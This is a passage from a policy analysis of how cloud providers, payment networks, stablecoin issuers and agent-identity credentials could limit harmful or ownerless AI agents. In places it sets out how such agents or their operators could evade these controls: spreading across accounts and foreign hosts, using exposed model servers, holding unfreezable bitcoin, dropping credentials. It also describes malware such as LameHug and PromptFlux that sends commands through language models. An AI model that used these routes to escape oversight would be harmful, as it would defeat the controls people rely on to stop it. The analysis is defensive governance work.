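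The hosting industry opposed the proposal. Slack, Duffy and colleagues, in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, pointed out that its definition of a cloud service included firms that only relay traffic or look up domain names. Most members of i2Coalition, the trade group that submitted *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), are small or medium-sized businesses, for which verification costs more per customer. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, doubted in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the checks would stop skilled attackers. It cited Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American infrastructure using valid accounts. Checking a customer's identity when an account opens does little to stop someone who later takes over the account.

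In spring 2026, American cloud companies still had no binding duty to verify their customers, according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* in Issues in Science and Technology. The article describes how Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used Amazon's cloud to reach Nvidia chips it could not legally buy. Reuters journalists found this in Chinese procurement documents.

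Cases like this have shaped the later measures, which mostly try to stop Chinese organisations from renting chips they are barred from buying.

| Measure | Whom it concerns | What it would require or allow | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-identification rule | Foreign customers of American cloud companies | Identity checks for any account, and reports on the training of some large models | Proposed in January 2024; not in force in spring 2026 |
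| Know-your-customer bill | Foreign customers, especially those tied to specified foreign entities | Identity checks, and a ban on customers found to be carrying out cyberattacks | Proposed in the House in January 2026 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Foreigners using American-controlled technology over a network | Licences for whatever remote access the Commerce Department decides to control | Passed the House in January 2026; in a Senate committee in March |
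| Cloud Security Act | Cloud companies that suspect misuse | Voluntary reports to the Commerce Department | Introduced in June 2026 |
| Remote-access rule for data centres | Companies based in China, Macau and other countries under American arms embargoes | Licences for chips in data centres that supply them with large amounts of computing | In force since 19 November 2026 |

The know-your-customer bill comes closest to covering agents. Gottheimer (2026), in *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies*, presents it as a way to find foreign entities training AI models, but the identity checks would apply to all foreign customers. The bill's ban would cover any cyberattack by a customer from a specified foreign entity, whether or not the customer trained a model. Gottheimer's later Cloud Security Act would merely allow companies to report suspected misuse,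 according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that the bill would give the department authority over remote access without specifying which controls to impose. The Senate version mentions training models that could help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

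The November rule acts through existing chip export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that the aim is to control computing on a scale suited to "training or running" advanced models. Data centres that already served the affected companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule may slow Chinese developers, including some that publish open weights, but it does not cover someone who rents one GPU to run a model those developers have already released.

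### How little computing an agent needs

Palisade's most successful open-weight agent ran on the A100, a data-centre chip that can perform about 312 trillion operations a second at the precision commonly used for AI. At full speed, one A100 performs about 10²² operations a year. Biden's order required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, 10,000 times as many.

Renting one A100 costs about $8,800 to $17,500 a year at the price of $1 to $2 an hour that Palisade reported in 2026. Reaching the threshold in a year would take 10,000 of them, even if they ran constantly, and cost $88 million to $175 million. The threshold therefore covers only a few very large customers.

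Running an agent takes far less computing than a training run at the threshold. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or short piece of text, so a model with 27 billion parameters performs about 54 billion operations per token. An agent that processed a billion tokens in a year would need about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, about half a percent of what the A100 could do in that time. Nearly two million such agents together would use as much computing as one training run at the threshold.

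The November rule measures computing capacity, not total operations. It multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each value, which gives 312 × 16, or 4,992, for an A100. The rule applies when a company gets access to chips totaling more than 12 million on this measure, or about 2,400 A100s. Renting that many would cost $21 million to $42 million a year.

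Lowering the thresholds would not solve this problem. A rule that covered a single GPU would cover almost everyone who rents one, so providers could no longer use the amount of computing to help tell harmful customers from harmless ones. They would have to rely on customers' identities, complaints from victims, and any patterns they could see in the traffic.

### Duties in China and the European Union

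China already requires identity checks on all cloud customers, Chinese and foreign. Its law against telecom and online fraud, in force since December 2022, obliges providers of cloud services, server hosting and several other internet services to obtain customers' real identities and refuse those who don't provide them. Universal checks are therefore practical for a large cloud industry, though they deprive lawful customers of anonymity and can be evaded with borrowed or stolen identities.

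The European Union mostly regulates what hosts do once they learn of a problem. Under the Digital Services Act, hosting companies must let people report illegal content, and must tell the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life. The act rules out a general duty to monitor customers. NIS2, a cybersecurity directive, requires cloud companies to manage risks to their own systems and report serious incidents. Neither law requires a cloud company to verify the identity of everyone who rents a machine. A European host could therefore switch off an agent after a complaint without knowing who operated it.

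### Companies that run open-weight models for others

Many operators of open-weight agents never rent a GPU. Instead, they pay firms such as Together AI and Fireworks, which run the models on their own machines and charge by the amount of text processed. Suppose such a service charges $0.30 per million tokens, while a GPU rents for $1.50 an hour, or $36 a day. The service is cheaper unless the agent uses more than 120 million tokens a day, so most small operators save money by using it instead of hosting the model themselves.

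Running an agent through a service that offers ready-made models gives that service more power over the agent, because it can read the prompts and answers, look for misuse and close the account. Heim and colleagues left such services outside their scheme, though they thought similar measures could help there. However, a service may choose to keep no record of its customers' prompts, because many businesses want privacy.

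Malicious software has already depended on a service of this kind. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team described LameHug, a program that attackers emailed to government officials. On a victim's computer, it sent requests to an open-weight Qwen model through Hugging Face's interface, then ran the commands the model returned for collecting information about the computer and copying documents. The team linked LameHug, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group tied to Russian military intelligence.

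LameHug needed an access key that Hugging Face could revoke. Researchers at the security firm SentinelOne found 284 different keys in samples of the program, and suggested that the attackers had included so many so that it would keep working if some were blocked. The published accounts do not establish that revoking the keys ended the campaign. A clearer case of an intermediary acting involves Google's closed model, Gemini. In November 2025, Google reported that it had disabled accounts and other resources linked to PromptFlux, an experimental program that prompted Gemini to rewrite the program's code to avoid detection.

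An attacker can avoid depending on a hosted service by running the model themselves. PromptLock, a ransomware prototype discovered in August 2025 and built as an experiment by researchers at New York University, used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b through Ollama, free software for running models on one's own machine. No model company could have cut it off by revoking a key. Hosted services are a useful chokepoint against operators who want cheap computing and little work, but a weak one against those who expect to lose their accounts.

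### Removing a model from a repository

Repositories such as Hugging Face can take down a model's files, but they cannot delete copies people have already downloaded. In August 2024, Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from its Hugging Face page. Other users soon uploaded their own copies, and the model remained widely available.

Users also move banned files to other repositories. In May 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned those designed to imitate real people. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 such models to Hugging Face. The ban probably made the models harder for casual users to find, but they remained available.

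Removal should work better for obscure models, which few people have copied, and for very large ones such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cost money to store and share. It should work less well for smaller models such as Qwen3.8-27B, which fits on a cheap memory stick and which an operator can also run without a cloud company.

### Computers beyond the checks

People who own suitable hardware, such as a good gaming graphics card, don't need a cloud account to run agents. Rules for cloud providers cannot affect these machines, though a person with just one can run only a limited number of agents.

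Operators could also avoid American identity checks by using foreign hosts. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told the Commerce Department that checks by American companies alone would not stop attackers from using cloud services worldwide, and recommended agreeing on common requirements with allies. American checks could still hinder operators who move abroad, because they may face higher prices, slower connections or less reliable service.

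The hardest machines to account for are those whose owners have left them open to anyone on the internet. In January 2026, SentinelOne and the internet-scanning company Censys reported that over 293 days they had found about 175,000 such machines running Ollama, across 130 countries. Nearly half were set up to let a model use tools, which could allow it to take actions as well as write text.

That total overstates how much computing was available at any one time. Many hosts appeared only briefly, and the researchers found that about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. Many could run only small models. Even so, a stranger who used one of these hosts would leave no customer record with a cloud company. The remedy is for owners to secure their machines, and providers could help by scanning their own networks and warning customers whose model servers are exposed.

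### Limits on scale

Cloud providers' checks can limit how many agents an operator runs much more effectively than they can prevent a single agent from running. Suppose a provider allows each new customer four GPUs and has a 1 percent chance each day of detecting any given account that runs a harmful agent. An operator with one account has a 74 percent chance of avoiding detection for 30 days. An operator who wants 10,000 GPUs needs 2,500 accounts, and the provider would detect about 25 of them on the first day.

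Buying replacement identities might not cost much. Replacing 25 accounts a day at $50 each would cost $1,250, compared with $360,000 a day to rent 10,000 GPUs at $1.50 an hour each. The greater danger for the operator is that one closed account exposes the others, perhaps because they share a payment method or run identical software. Providers would find it much harder to link the accounts if the operator spread them among companies that don't exchange information.

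Checking customers again after they open an account could also help with ownerless agents. The 2024 proposal included periodic verification of customers' details. If nobody confirmed them, the provider could send repeated warnings, then restrict the machine, and then switch it off, as long as lawful customers had enough time to reply.

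## Payment networks and digital money

An agent can pay for computing power and other services through banks and card networks, or in digital currency, which it can hold without a bank account.

### Where a card payment can stop

McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, describe five parties to a Visa or Mastercard payment: the buyer, the buyer's bank (the issuing bank), the card network, the seller's bank (the acquiring bank) and the seller, or merchant. If an agent pays $180 for the camera lens in the earlier example, the payment goes through these steps:

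1. The agent enters the card details on the merchant's site. The merchant can reject the order, and many merchants use software that looks for signs of fraud, such as a buyer whose location doesn't match the card's billing address.
2. The merchant sends the request to its acquiring bank, which can refuse to serve the merchant or close its account.
3. The network passes the request to the issuing bank. The network can also fine or expel banks that break its rules.
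4. The issuing bank approves or declines, often within seconds. It sees the price, the acquiring bank, the country and a code for the merchant's type of business, but normally not what the buyer ordered.
5. The money moves about a day later. The buyer can still dispute the charge months afterwards.

Neither bank can normally tell whether a person or a program entered the card number. The acquiring bank investigates merchants before serving them, because it must cover refunds if a merchant disappears. When a processor drops a merchant for fraud or rule-breaking, it adds the merchant to a Mastercard list called MATCH. Other processors check that list, as GoDaddy explains to its customers, so a merchant that loses one account will struggle to open another. A buyer whose bank declines a purchase can often use a different card.

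### Signed permission for agents

Denton noted that by September 2025, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal had announced plans to let agents make payments. Google published its Agent Payments Protocol the same month. Such systems help merchants recognise an agent and can keep a signed record of what its user allowed.

Google calls this record a mandate. For the lens, the user might approve the instruction "one used lens of this model, under $200, by Friday", and the user's device would sign it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the user signed the instruction and that nobody has changed it since. The merchant then signs an offer that lists the item and the price. If the user is present, they sign the offer too; otherwise, the agent relies on the earlier instruction. The card network and the issuing bank also receive a record showing that an agent took part.

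Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, replaces the card number with a token tied to one agent, so the bank can cut off the agent without cancelling the card. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced that October, agents sign their requests to a shop's website to help the shop tell them from unwanted software. In March 2026, Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent, a record format developed with Google that shows each party only the part it needs.

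These systems largely solve the problem of recognizing agents that use them, and a bank can decline a purchase that goes beyond the user's instruction. But a mandate records the user's permission without recording the purpose of the purchase, so a fraudster can sign a valid one for renting servers. As with registered wallets, an operator can also bypass these systems by giving the agent an ordinary card.

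American regulators have not yet settled how banks should manage even their own agents. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) point out in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* that regulators' April 2026 guidance on banks' models excludes agentic AI, on the grounds that it is new and changing quickly.

### Tracing the banks behind spam

The best evidence that payments can be a chokepoint comes from *Click Trajectories* (2011), a study of sellers whose medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software were advertised through spam email in 2010. For the study, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion web links from three months of spam and identified the sales networks behind them. They then placed more than 100 orders and obtained the bank details for 76.

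Only 13 banks handled those payments. When the researchers weighted the results by spam volume, three banks accounted for more than 95 percent of the advertised goods.

Other services were concentrated too. A single Russian company had registered almost 40 percent of the advertised domains. But a spammer could buy a new domain name for less than a dollar and choose from thousands of hosting companies. Merchant accounts were much harder to replace, and the researchers found no provider that would open one in less than five days. They kept ordering for four months after the main study, and only one new bank appeared.

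Levchenko and colleagues measured how concentrated the payments were but didn't test what would happen if banks closed the accounts. They proposed that American issuing banks refuse certain kinds of payment to the banks that served spammers. With a few test purchases, investigators could update the list of these banks faster than a seller could find a new bank.

### What happened when banks closed the accounts

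Soon afterwards, software and drug companies began complaining to the card networks about sellers' merchant accounts, and McCoy and colleagues measured the effect. They followed 40 sales networks, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling software, over two years. They attempted 676 orders, of which 429 succeeded, and obtained records of about 170 complaints. With few exceptions, an account that drew a complaint disappeared within 30 days.

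The table shows what happened the next time the researchers tried to buy from a seller after one of its accounts had disappeared.

| Accounts that disappeared | Paid through the same bank | Paid through a different bank | No further purchase succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines, no complaint (141) | 49 | 66 | 26 |
| Medicines, complaint (32) | 3 | 25 | 4 |
| Software, no complaint (44) | 18 | 18 | 8 |
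| Software, complaint (16) | 2 | 8 | 6 |

After a complaint, sellers rarely stayed with the same bank. Software sales ended after 38 percent of the accounts with complaints and 18 percent of those without. Medicine sales did not show this pattern, ending after 13 percent and 18 percent, respectively. These differences are only suggestive because the samples are small and the companies chose which accounts to complain about.

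One participant in the software trade wrote on a Russian-language forum that "the sun is setting" on it. McCoy and colleagues think the software campaign worked better than the one against medicines because it covered every seller and went after each new account. The medicines campaign was less complete, and its targets were richer and more sophisticated.

Moving to another bank was also expensive. Acquiring banks commonly held back 10 percent of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds and fines. A merchant that took $1 million a month could have $600,000 at risk when its account closed.

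Sellers responded by trying to spot investigators, since a complaint required a test purchase. They phoned buyers or asked for identity documents, which drove away real customers, and one marketer reported that only about 10 percent of orders were going through. Some sellers dropped the products of the company that had complained. Others disguised what they sold, and the share of medicine payments with the wrong business code rose from about 10 percent to nearly 70 percent. Software sellers who turned to PayPal or bitcoin had little success.

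McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* describes dishonest payment processors that share blacklists to screen out test purchases. According to Recorded Future's *Market Opportunities and Advanced Strategies Increase the Impact and Resilience*, fraudulent shops still try to hide the links between their websites and their merchant accounts, which they would have little reason to do if the accounts were easy to replace.

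An agent that runs a fraudulent shop would need a merchant account too, so this evidence applies directly to it. The evidence is much less relevant to an agent that only spends money, because ordinary payment cards are far easier to get than merchant accounts.

### Wallets without a bank

A digital-currency wallet is essentially a secret key, a long random number that a program can generate without anyone's permission. Whoever holds the key can sign payments, which a network of computers records on a shared public ledger called a blockchain.

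In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched x402, a standard that lets programs pay each other in this way. It takes its name from 402, a long-reserved web code meaning "payment required". When an agent requests a page or data, the server replies with that code, a price and an address to pay. The agent then resends its request with a signed payment attached. The server, or a company acting for it, checks the payment, delivers the data and has the payment recorded on a blockchain. The standard requires no card or identity check. It also suits purchases of a cent or less, where the fixed fees on a card payment would exceed the price.

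These payments mostly use stablecoins, digital tokens whose issuer promises to exchange each one for a dollar. The largest issuers, Tether and Circle, can block an address. Its owner still has the key, but the program that runs the token rejects any transfer. An agent without a bank can therefore still depend on a company that can block its payments. Denton predicted that stablecoin issuers and exchanges would become chokepoints even in decentralised networks.

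The US GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025, treats stablecoin issuers as financial institutions under the law on money laundering. It will require them to be able to block or freeze coins, and to do so when they receive a lawful order. The order must identify the coins or accounts and can be reviewed in court. The Act takes effect by 18 January 2027 at the latest. It doesn't require people who keep coins in their own software wallets to prove their identity, so an agent could receive stablecoins from another wallet without anyone checking who operates the agent.

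### Tornado Cash and code without an operator

Bitcoin and ether, the two largest digital currencies, have no issuer, and some of the services that handle them have no operator. Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that pools users' deposits, making it hard to link a withdrawal to its deposit. In 2020 its developers gave up the ability to change or stop the main programs.

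The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022. It said that users had laundered more than $7 billion through the service, including $455 million that North Korean hackers had stolen. The sanctions barred Americans from using the service, and Circle froze about $75,000 of its own coins at the listed addresses, but Tornado Cash's programs kept running.

Six users sued, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The law allowed it to block the property of foreigners, and the court held that code nobody can change, own or stop others from using is not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

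Congress could still change the law, and the ruling doesn't protect the people behind such a service. In August 2025 a jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, though it could not agree on two other charges. The ruling is also more relevant to the money an agent uses than to the agent itself, because thousands of computers run the same blockchain program at once, while an agent's model runs on particular machines whose owners can switch them off.

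Thieves kept using Tornado Cash. Global Ledger (2026), a company that traces digital currency, found the service in about 42 percent of the 2025 thefts it studied. Victims recovered about 7 percent of the stolen money. In roughly three-quarters of the 255 thefts, the thieves had moved the funds before anyone disclosed the theft, so a freeze would often have come too late.

### What issuers stopped after the Binance theft

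On 29 October 2026, hackers stole more than $6 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that the thieves took most of the money in about 20 minutes. Tether froze $971 million of its coins 37 minutes after the main transfers, and Circle froze $823 million three minutes later. Issuers had blocked about $2.4 billion within roughly an hour, according to EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026).

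The tracing firm Elliptic put the total loss at $6.43 billion. By 20 November, $2.85 billion (44 percent) had been frozen or seized, while $2.35 billion remained at addresses linked to the thieves, mostly in bitcoin and ether (Radar Digital, *Binance hack*, 2026). The share that issuers can freeze depends heavily on which assets the thieves take. When hackers stole about $49 million from the Brazilian exchange Mercado Bitcoin a few days after the Binance theft, issuers froze only about $10 million (Web3 Is Going Just Great, *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise*, 2026).

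Freezing money does not return it to its owner. American authorities won court approval to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of the money already frozen, but Stone (2026) reported in *Binance Hack Money* on 16 November that nobody had yet got any of it back. One investigator counted $32 million as recovered, about 0.5 percent of the loss, and even that was locked in a protected wallet. Binance reimbursed its customers in full from its own reserves.

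For the coins without an issuer, Binance obtained a worldwide freezing order from a court in Abu Dhabi, covering about 26,000 addresses. Binance can serve the order by sending transactions to those addresses. *Binance’s Bitcoin Court Orders Test Legal Enforcement* (Thompson, 2026) treats this as a test of what a court can do about assets that no central party can freeze. The order cannot stop a bitcoin transfer, but it may persuade an exchange to hold the coins if they arrive there.

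### Exchanges as the way out

The Binance theft partly supports Denton's claim that agents would still need exchanges to turn digital currency into ordinary money. Three weeks after the theft, Elliptic had found few signs that the thieves had cashed out, though they had spread the stolen funds across more than 27,000 wallets. By late November they were making progress, using a bitcoin mixing service and THORChain, an exchange that the FBI had urged not to help them, according to AsiaOne's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026).

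Regulated exchanges are not reliable barriers either. According to court papers cited in The Block's *North Koreans posed as US citizens to steal crypto and data*, North Korean hackers moved the proceeds of an earlier theft to exchange accounts they had opened with fake Malaysian identity documents. Binance pleaded guilty in 2023 to operating without basic safeguards against money laundering. ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, found that the exchange continued to profit from hundreds of millions of dollars in tainted transactions.

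Even imperfect checks make it difficult to cash out a very large sum. If each false account could convert $10,000 before an exchange became suspicious, thieves with $2.35 billion would need 235,000 accounts. An agent that rents one GPU at $1.50 an hour spends about $13,000 a year, which two such accounts could cover.

An agent can pay its hosting company in digital currency without using an exchange, but the company probably needs one to pay for electricity and staff. The exchange then sees a hosting business with normal revenue and learns nothing about the agent. Denton's chokepoint still exists, but only the hosting company can identify the customer. If more suppliers accept stablecoins and spend them directly, enforcement will depend less on exchanges and more on stablecoin issuers.

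### Harms that need an income and harms that don't

Payment companies have the most power over activities whose purpose is to make money. A fraudulent shop has no reason to stay open if it can't collect from its customers, which is why the software sellers that McCoy and colleagues followed often gave up. To make a profit, the operator has to receive many payments from strangers. Some of them will complain, and each complaint gives a bank something to investigate.

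An operator who wants to sabotage a power company or spy on a former partner needs no income and could rent one GPU with an ordinary card. The issuing bank would have no reason to decline the payment, though its records could help the police find the operator later. If the agent runs on a home computer or a stolen machine, there may be no payment to trace.

Money can limit how long an ownerless agent survives. With $20,000 in stablecoins, it could rent a GPU at $36 a day for about 18 months. The issuer could end that early by freezing the coins, but only if someone had linked the wallet to the agent, and a small, regular hosting bill gives people little reason to investigate. Bitcoin has no issuer that could freeze it, so if the agent held bitcoin, the hosting company would have to stop serving it. To keep running after its savings ran out, the agent would have to get money from customers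 or victims, whose complaints would make it easier to notice.

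## Agent identity requirements

To refuse unlicensed agents, a bank or hosting company first has to recognise them, but a card number or wallet address does not show whether software is using it. An agent credential could provide that information. It is a verifiable statement about an agent, usually signed with a secret key so that others can detect a forgery.

A credential might prove any of four things, and proposals for "agent identity" often run them together.

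| What the credential proves | Who could vouch for it | What a website still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Who operates the agent | A company that has checked the operator's documents | Whether the operator is honest |
| What the agent may do | The account holder who gave permission | Whether someone has since hijacked the agent |
| Which model and software it runs | The developer, or a security chip in the machine | How the agent will behave |
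| That a human stands behind it | An organisation that has verified the person | Who the person is |

An agent could prove that a well-known company operates it and still lack permission to use a particular customer's account. It could also have that permission without revealing who gave it.

When an operator self-hosts, the hardest parts of an agent's identity to prove are which model and software it runs. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that a model card, a developer's description of a model, has no cryptographic link to the model actually running. An operator could name a model with strong safety training while running a version fine-tuned to remove that training. A security chip could check the files, but the same weights can still produce different outputs from the same input.

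A credential is also only as reliable as its issuer. Chan and colleagues give the example of TrustArc, formerly TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. One study found that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified sites.

### Linking an agent to a person

Identity binding, as Chan and colleagues use the term, means authenticating a person or company and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. In the lens example, an identity company could check the operator's passport and issue a credential to the agent. The camera seller would see a reference number, while the identity company would keep the name and release it only if, say, a court ordered it to. Internet providers already hold their customers' names and can disclose them in criminal investigations.

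Some services can already link an agent's actions to a verified identity. A bank has verified its customer, so it can attribute an agent's payments to that customer by default. Many other services have only a pseudonym for each user, and agents that deal directly with each other have no comparable system. Chan and colleagues doubt that anyone could link every mouse click to an identity, and suggest linking groups of actions instead. For example, a shop might need a link for a purchase but not for each page the agent viewed before it.

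Platforms have their own reasons to want identity binding, including fraud prevention. Chan and colleagues cite a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music with AI and streaming it through fake accounts. Requiring a verified person behind each account would have made that fraud more expensive.

An agent can remain linked to a person who no longer controls it. Requiring operators to renew their credentials, like periodic checks on cloud customers, would eventually shut out an ownerless agent.

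### One signed request

The most developed way for an agent to identify itself to a website is Web Bot Auth. Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many sites, uses it to verify agents. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests with the same underlying standard. If the lens-buying agent used this method, its visit to a shop would go as follows:

1. **Key registration.** The operator generates a secret key and a matching public key, and publishes the public key at a fixed address on a web domain the operator controls. The operator can also register it with a company such as Cloudflare.
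2. **Signature.** When the agent requests the lens page, its software attaches the address of the public key, an expiry time and a signature. It computes the signature from these details and the name of the shop's site, so nobody can reuse it on another site.
3. **The site's check.** The shop's server, or Cloudflare on the shop's behalf, obtains the public key and tests the signature. The test fails if a different key made the signature or if someone has altered the signed details. The server also rejects a signature that has expired.
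4. **Decision.** The shop applies its own rules. It might give a known company's agent the page, limit how often an unfamiliar one can visit, and refuse one that has caused trouble before.

A valid signature shows an online shop that a request came from someone who holds the key for a particular domain. This is useful if the domain belongs to OpenAI, but if it belongs to a stranger who bought it yesterday, the shop has learned almost nothing unless a registry has verified the owner.

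The signature also doesn't prove what the customer allowed. Many services handle permissions with OAuth, the standard behind "Log in with Google" buttons. Suppose the operator wants the agent to email the seller. The operator's email company shows the operator a list of the permissions the agent is requesting. If the operator approves, the company gives the agent a token, a string of characters that the agent sends with each request. The token covers only the listed permissions, and the operator can cancel it without changing a password.

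An operator may want an agent only to ask one seller about one lens, but the narrowest permission on offer may be "read and send email". Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth handles a single step of delegation well but can't track delegation through a chain of several agents. If the agent hires a second agent to compare prices, it should pass on fewer permissions than it received, and no widely used standard lets the shop verify that. Otsuka and colleagues also cite a survey in which only 21.9 percent of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6 percent ran them on shared access keys, which make it hard to establish which agent did what.

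The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, discussed these problems at its November 2026 meeting in San Francisco. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a joint session of the groups working on OAuth and on WIMSE, a project on identity for running programs, where participants discussed how OAuth has blurred the difference between a piece of software and one running copy of it. An exploratory session called AUDIT covered how to trace delegation and actions among agents. Flanagan expects that deciding when to use such tools, and what information they should carry, will be at least as hard as building them.

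### Agents that present no credential

The central weakness of all these tools is that a credential gives information only about the agents that present one. Whether this matters depends on how a site treats agents that don't present one.

| | Default-allow site | Default-deny site |
|---|---|---|
| **Signed agent** | Enters, and the site can set limits for its operator or ban them later | Enters if its credential meets the site's rules |
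| **Unsigned agent** | Enters as an unknown visitor | Cannot enter |

If a default-allow site bans an agent, its operator can remove the agent's signature and return. Credentials on such a site help honest operators build a reputation, but they constrain an unlicensed agent only on a default-deny site, and only if a harmful operator can't easily get a credential.

Default-deny also blocks people who have no credential. Suppose a site receives 10,000 visits a day, of which 9,000 come from people using ordinary browsers, 700 from signed agents and 300 from unsigned agents. Fifteen of the unsigned agents are harmful. If the site refuses every visitor without a credential, it stops the 15 harmful agents but also turns away 285 harmless agents and all 9,000 people.

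No shop would turn away every visitor who lacks an agent credential, so it would exempt people, and a harmful agent could then try to pass as a person. The site's guesses about who is a person would be most likely to fail for people whose software behaves unusually, such as a blind customer using a tool that reads pages and fills in forms. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan et al., 2026) reports that many sites already block anything that looks automated because they can't distinguish useful agents from harmful ones, and that this obstructs accessibility tools. Conventional software has the same problem, since a program that has checked a supplier's stock every night for ten years has no agent credential either.

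Marro and colleagues propose a gentler alternative, in which a site publishes a file of rules for agents. The file might allow ten posts an hour, or require an agent to get a person's approval before following a link. Agents could comply without a credential, and the site could focus on blocking those that broke the rules. This would help a student's research agent, but a fraudster's agent could ignore the file, as many web scrapers ignore robots.txt, the older file the proposal builds on.

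A default-allow site can still reduce the number of harmless agents it would turn away if it later switched to default-deny. If it gave signed agents faster service, most lawful operators might sign. If 250 of the 285 harmless unsigned agents became signed, 50 unsigned agents would remain, and the harmful share among them would rise from 5 to 30 percent. Refusing all unsigned agents would then turn away 35 harmless ones instead of 285, though the site would still have the problem of recognising people. Large email providers followed a similar path before they began requiring bulk senders to use DMARC, a standard for authenticating email.

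*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that agents on the open internet operate without a central governing authority. No one can therefore decide for the whole web whether to refuse unsigned agents. A shop that refused them would lose sales to competitors that admitted them, so default-deny is more likely where a mistake costs the service itself a lot of money or where a law requires it.

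### Borrowed sessions and copied keys

Even a strict site may fail to detect an agent that works inside a person's own browser. When someone logs in to a shop, the site stores a small file, called a cookie, in the browser and uses it to recognise the customer on each new page. An agent that controls the same browser sends the same cookie from the same device. Loosemore (2026) concludes in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for leaders of public services and businesses, that a service should treat a valid session as evidence that someone controls the account, but should not assume that a person is operating it.

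The site can look for other clues, such as typing that is too regular, but it can only guess from them whether an agent is present. They can't show whether the customer asked for the agent's help. An open-weight agent on a home computer can work this way without any company's involvement, so its operator has no technical need for an agent credential.

A signing key is a small file that an operator can copy, along with the model's weights, to a thousand machines, and each copy can then produce valid signatures. If a site allows each key 60 requests a minute, the thousand copies share that limit, so copying doesn't increase their access to that site. But the site can't tell which copy sent a harmful request, and cancelling the key cuts off all of them. Cutting off every copy would be unfair to a company with one faulty agent, but useful against an agent that was spreading by copying itself.

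Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can enforce a rule of one credential per copy without tying credentials to hardware. A security chip can sign requests without releasing its key, so moving the agent's files to another computer wouldn't move its credential. Google's cloud service already ties agents' credentials to the environments they run in, which makes stolen ones useless elsewhere. A site that required hardware-tied credentials from everyone would exclude operators whose computers lacked a suitable chip. The requirement would also work poorly for agents that create short-lived helpers, since each helper might need a new credential for a task lasting a few seconds.

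### Limiting the action instead

Loosemore would control consequential actions no matter who requests them, extending the approach of the bank that capped transfers to new recipients. When an agent declares itself, a service would check the operator's signature, then the customer's permission, then the service's own limits. For everyone else, the service would apply only those limits, which include spending caps, a fresh request for the customer's confirmation, a receipt, and a way to undo the action.

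Suppose a pension company receives a request through a customer's account to change where it sends the customer's $1,200 monthly payment. The company can't tell whether the request came from the customer, an agent the customer uses, or a hijacked agent. It could ask for confirmation on the customer's phone, wait three days before making the change, and send a receipt explaining how to reverse it. The confirmation has to go somewhere the agent can't answer it, so a pop-up in the same browser wouldn't be enough.

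This protects account holders well but does less for other people. A fraudster who opens an account and sets an agent to work will confirm everything it does, so only the caps and the power to reverse an action help against that operator. Limits on single actions also don't reduce the number of lawful ones. Loosemore describes a Dutch municipality where objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400 percent after a company launched an AI platform for filing them. Officials had to process those objections, which people were entitled to file.

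Loosemore is also unsure whether the method will work outside payments. A bank can often return money, but a housing office that has given a flat to one family can't easily take it back and give it to another.

### The Singapore principle and the law

In May 2026, researchers, officials and AI companies met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety. The resulting report, published in July, sets out ten principles for managing agents. One is traceable identity, which means that others should be able to establish which agent did something, for whom, and with what permission. Each agent would have a unique, verifiable identifier, as well as credentials that expire, cover only specified actions and can't be transferred to another agent.

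Under the principle, model developers would supply verifiable information about a model and report major changes to it, and agent developers would build the systems that issue credentials. Organisations that deploy agents would manage the credentials and decide what happens to them when an agent keeps running after the session in which someone authorised it. For a self-hosted agent, one person may hold most of these roles, and a person who intends harm has no reason to carry them out. The principle is non-binding guidance, so it mainly gives responsible organisations a common standard.

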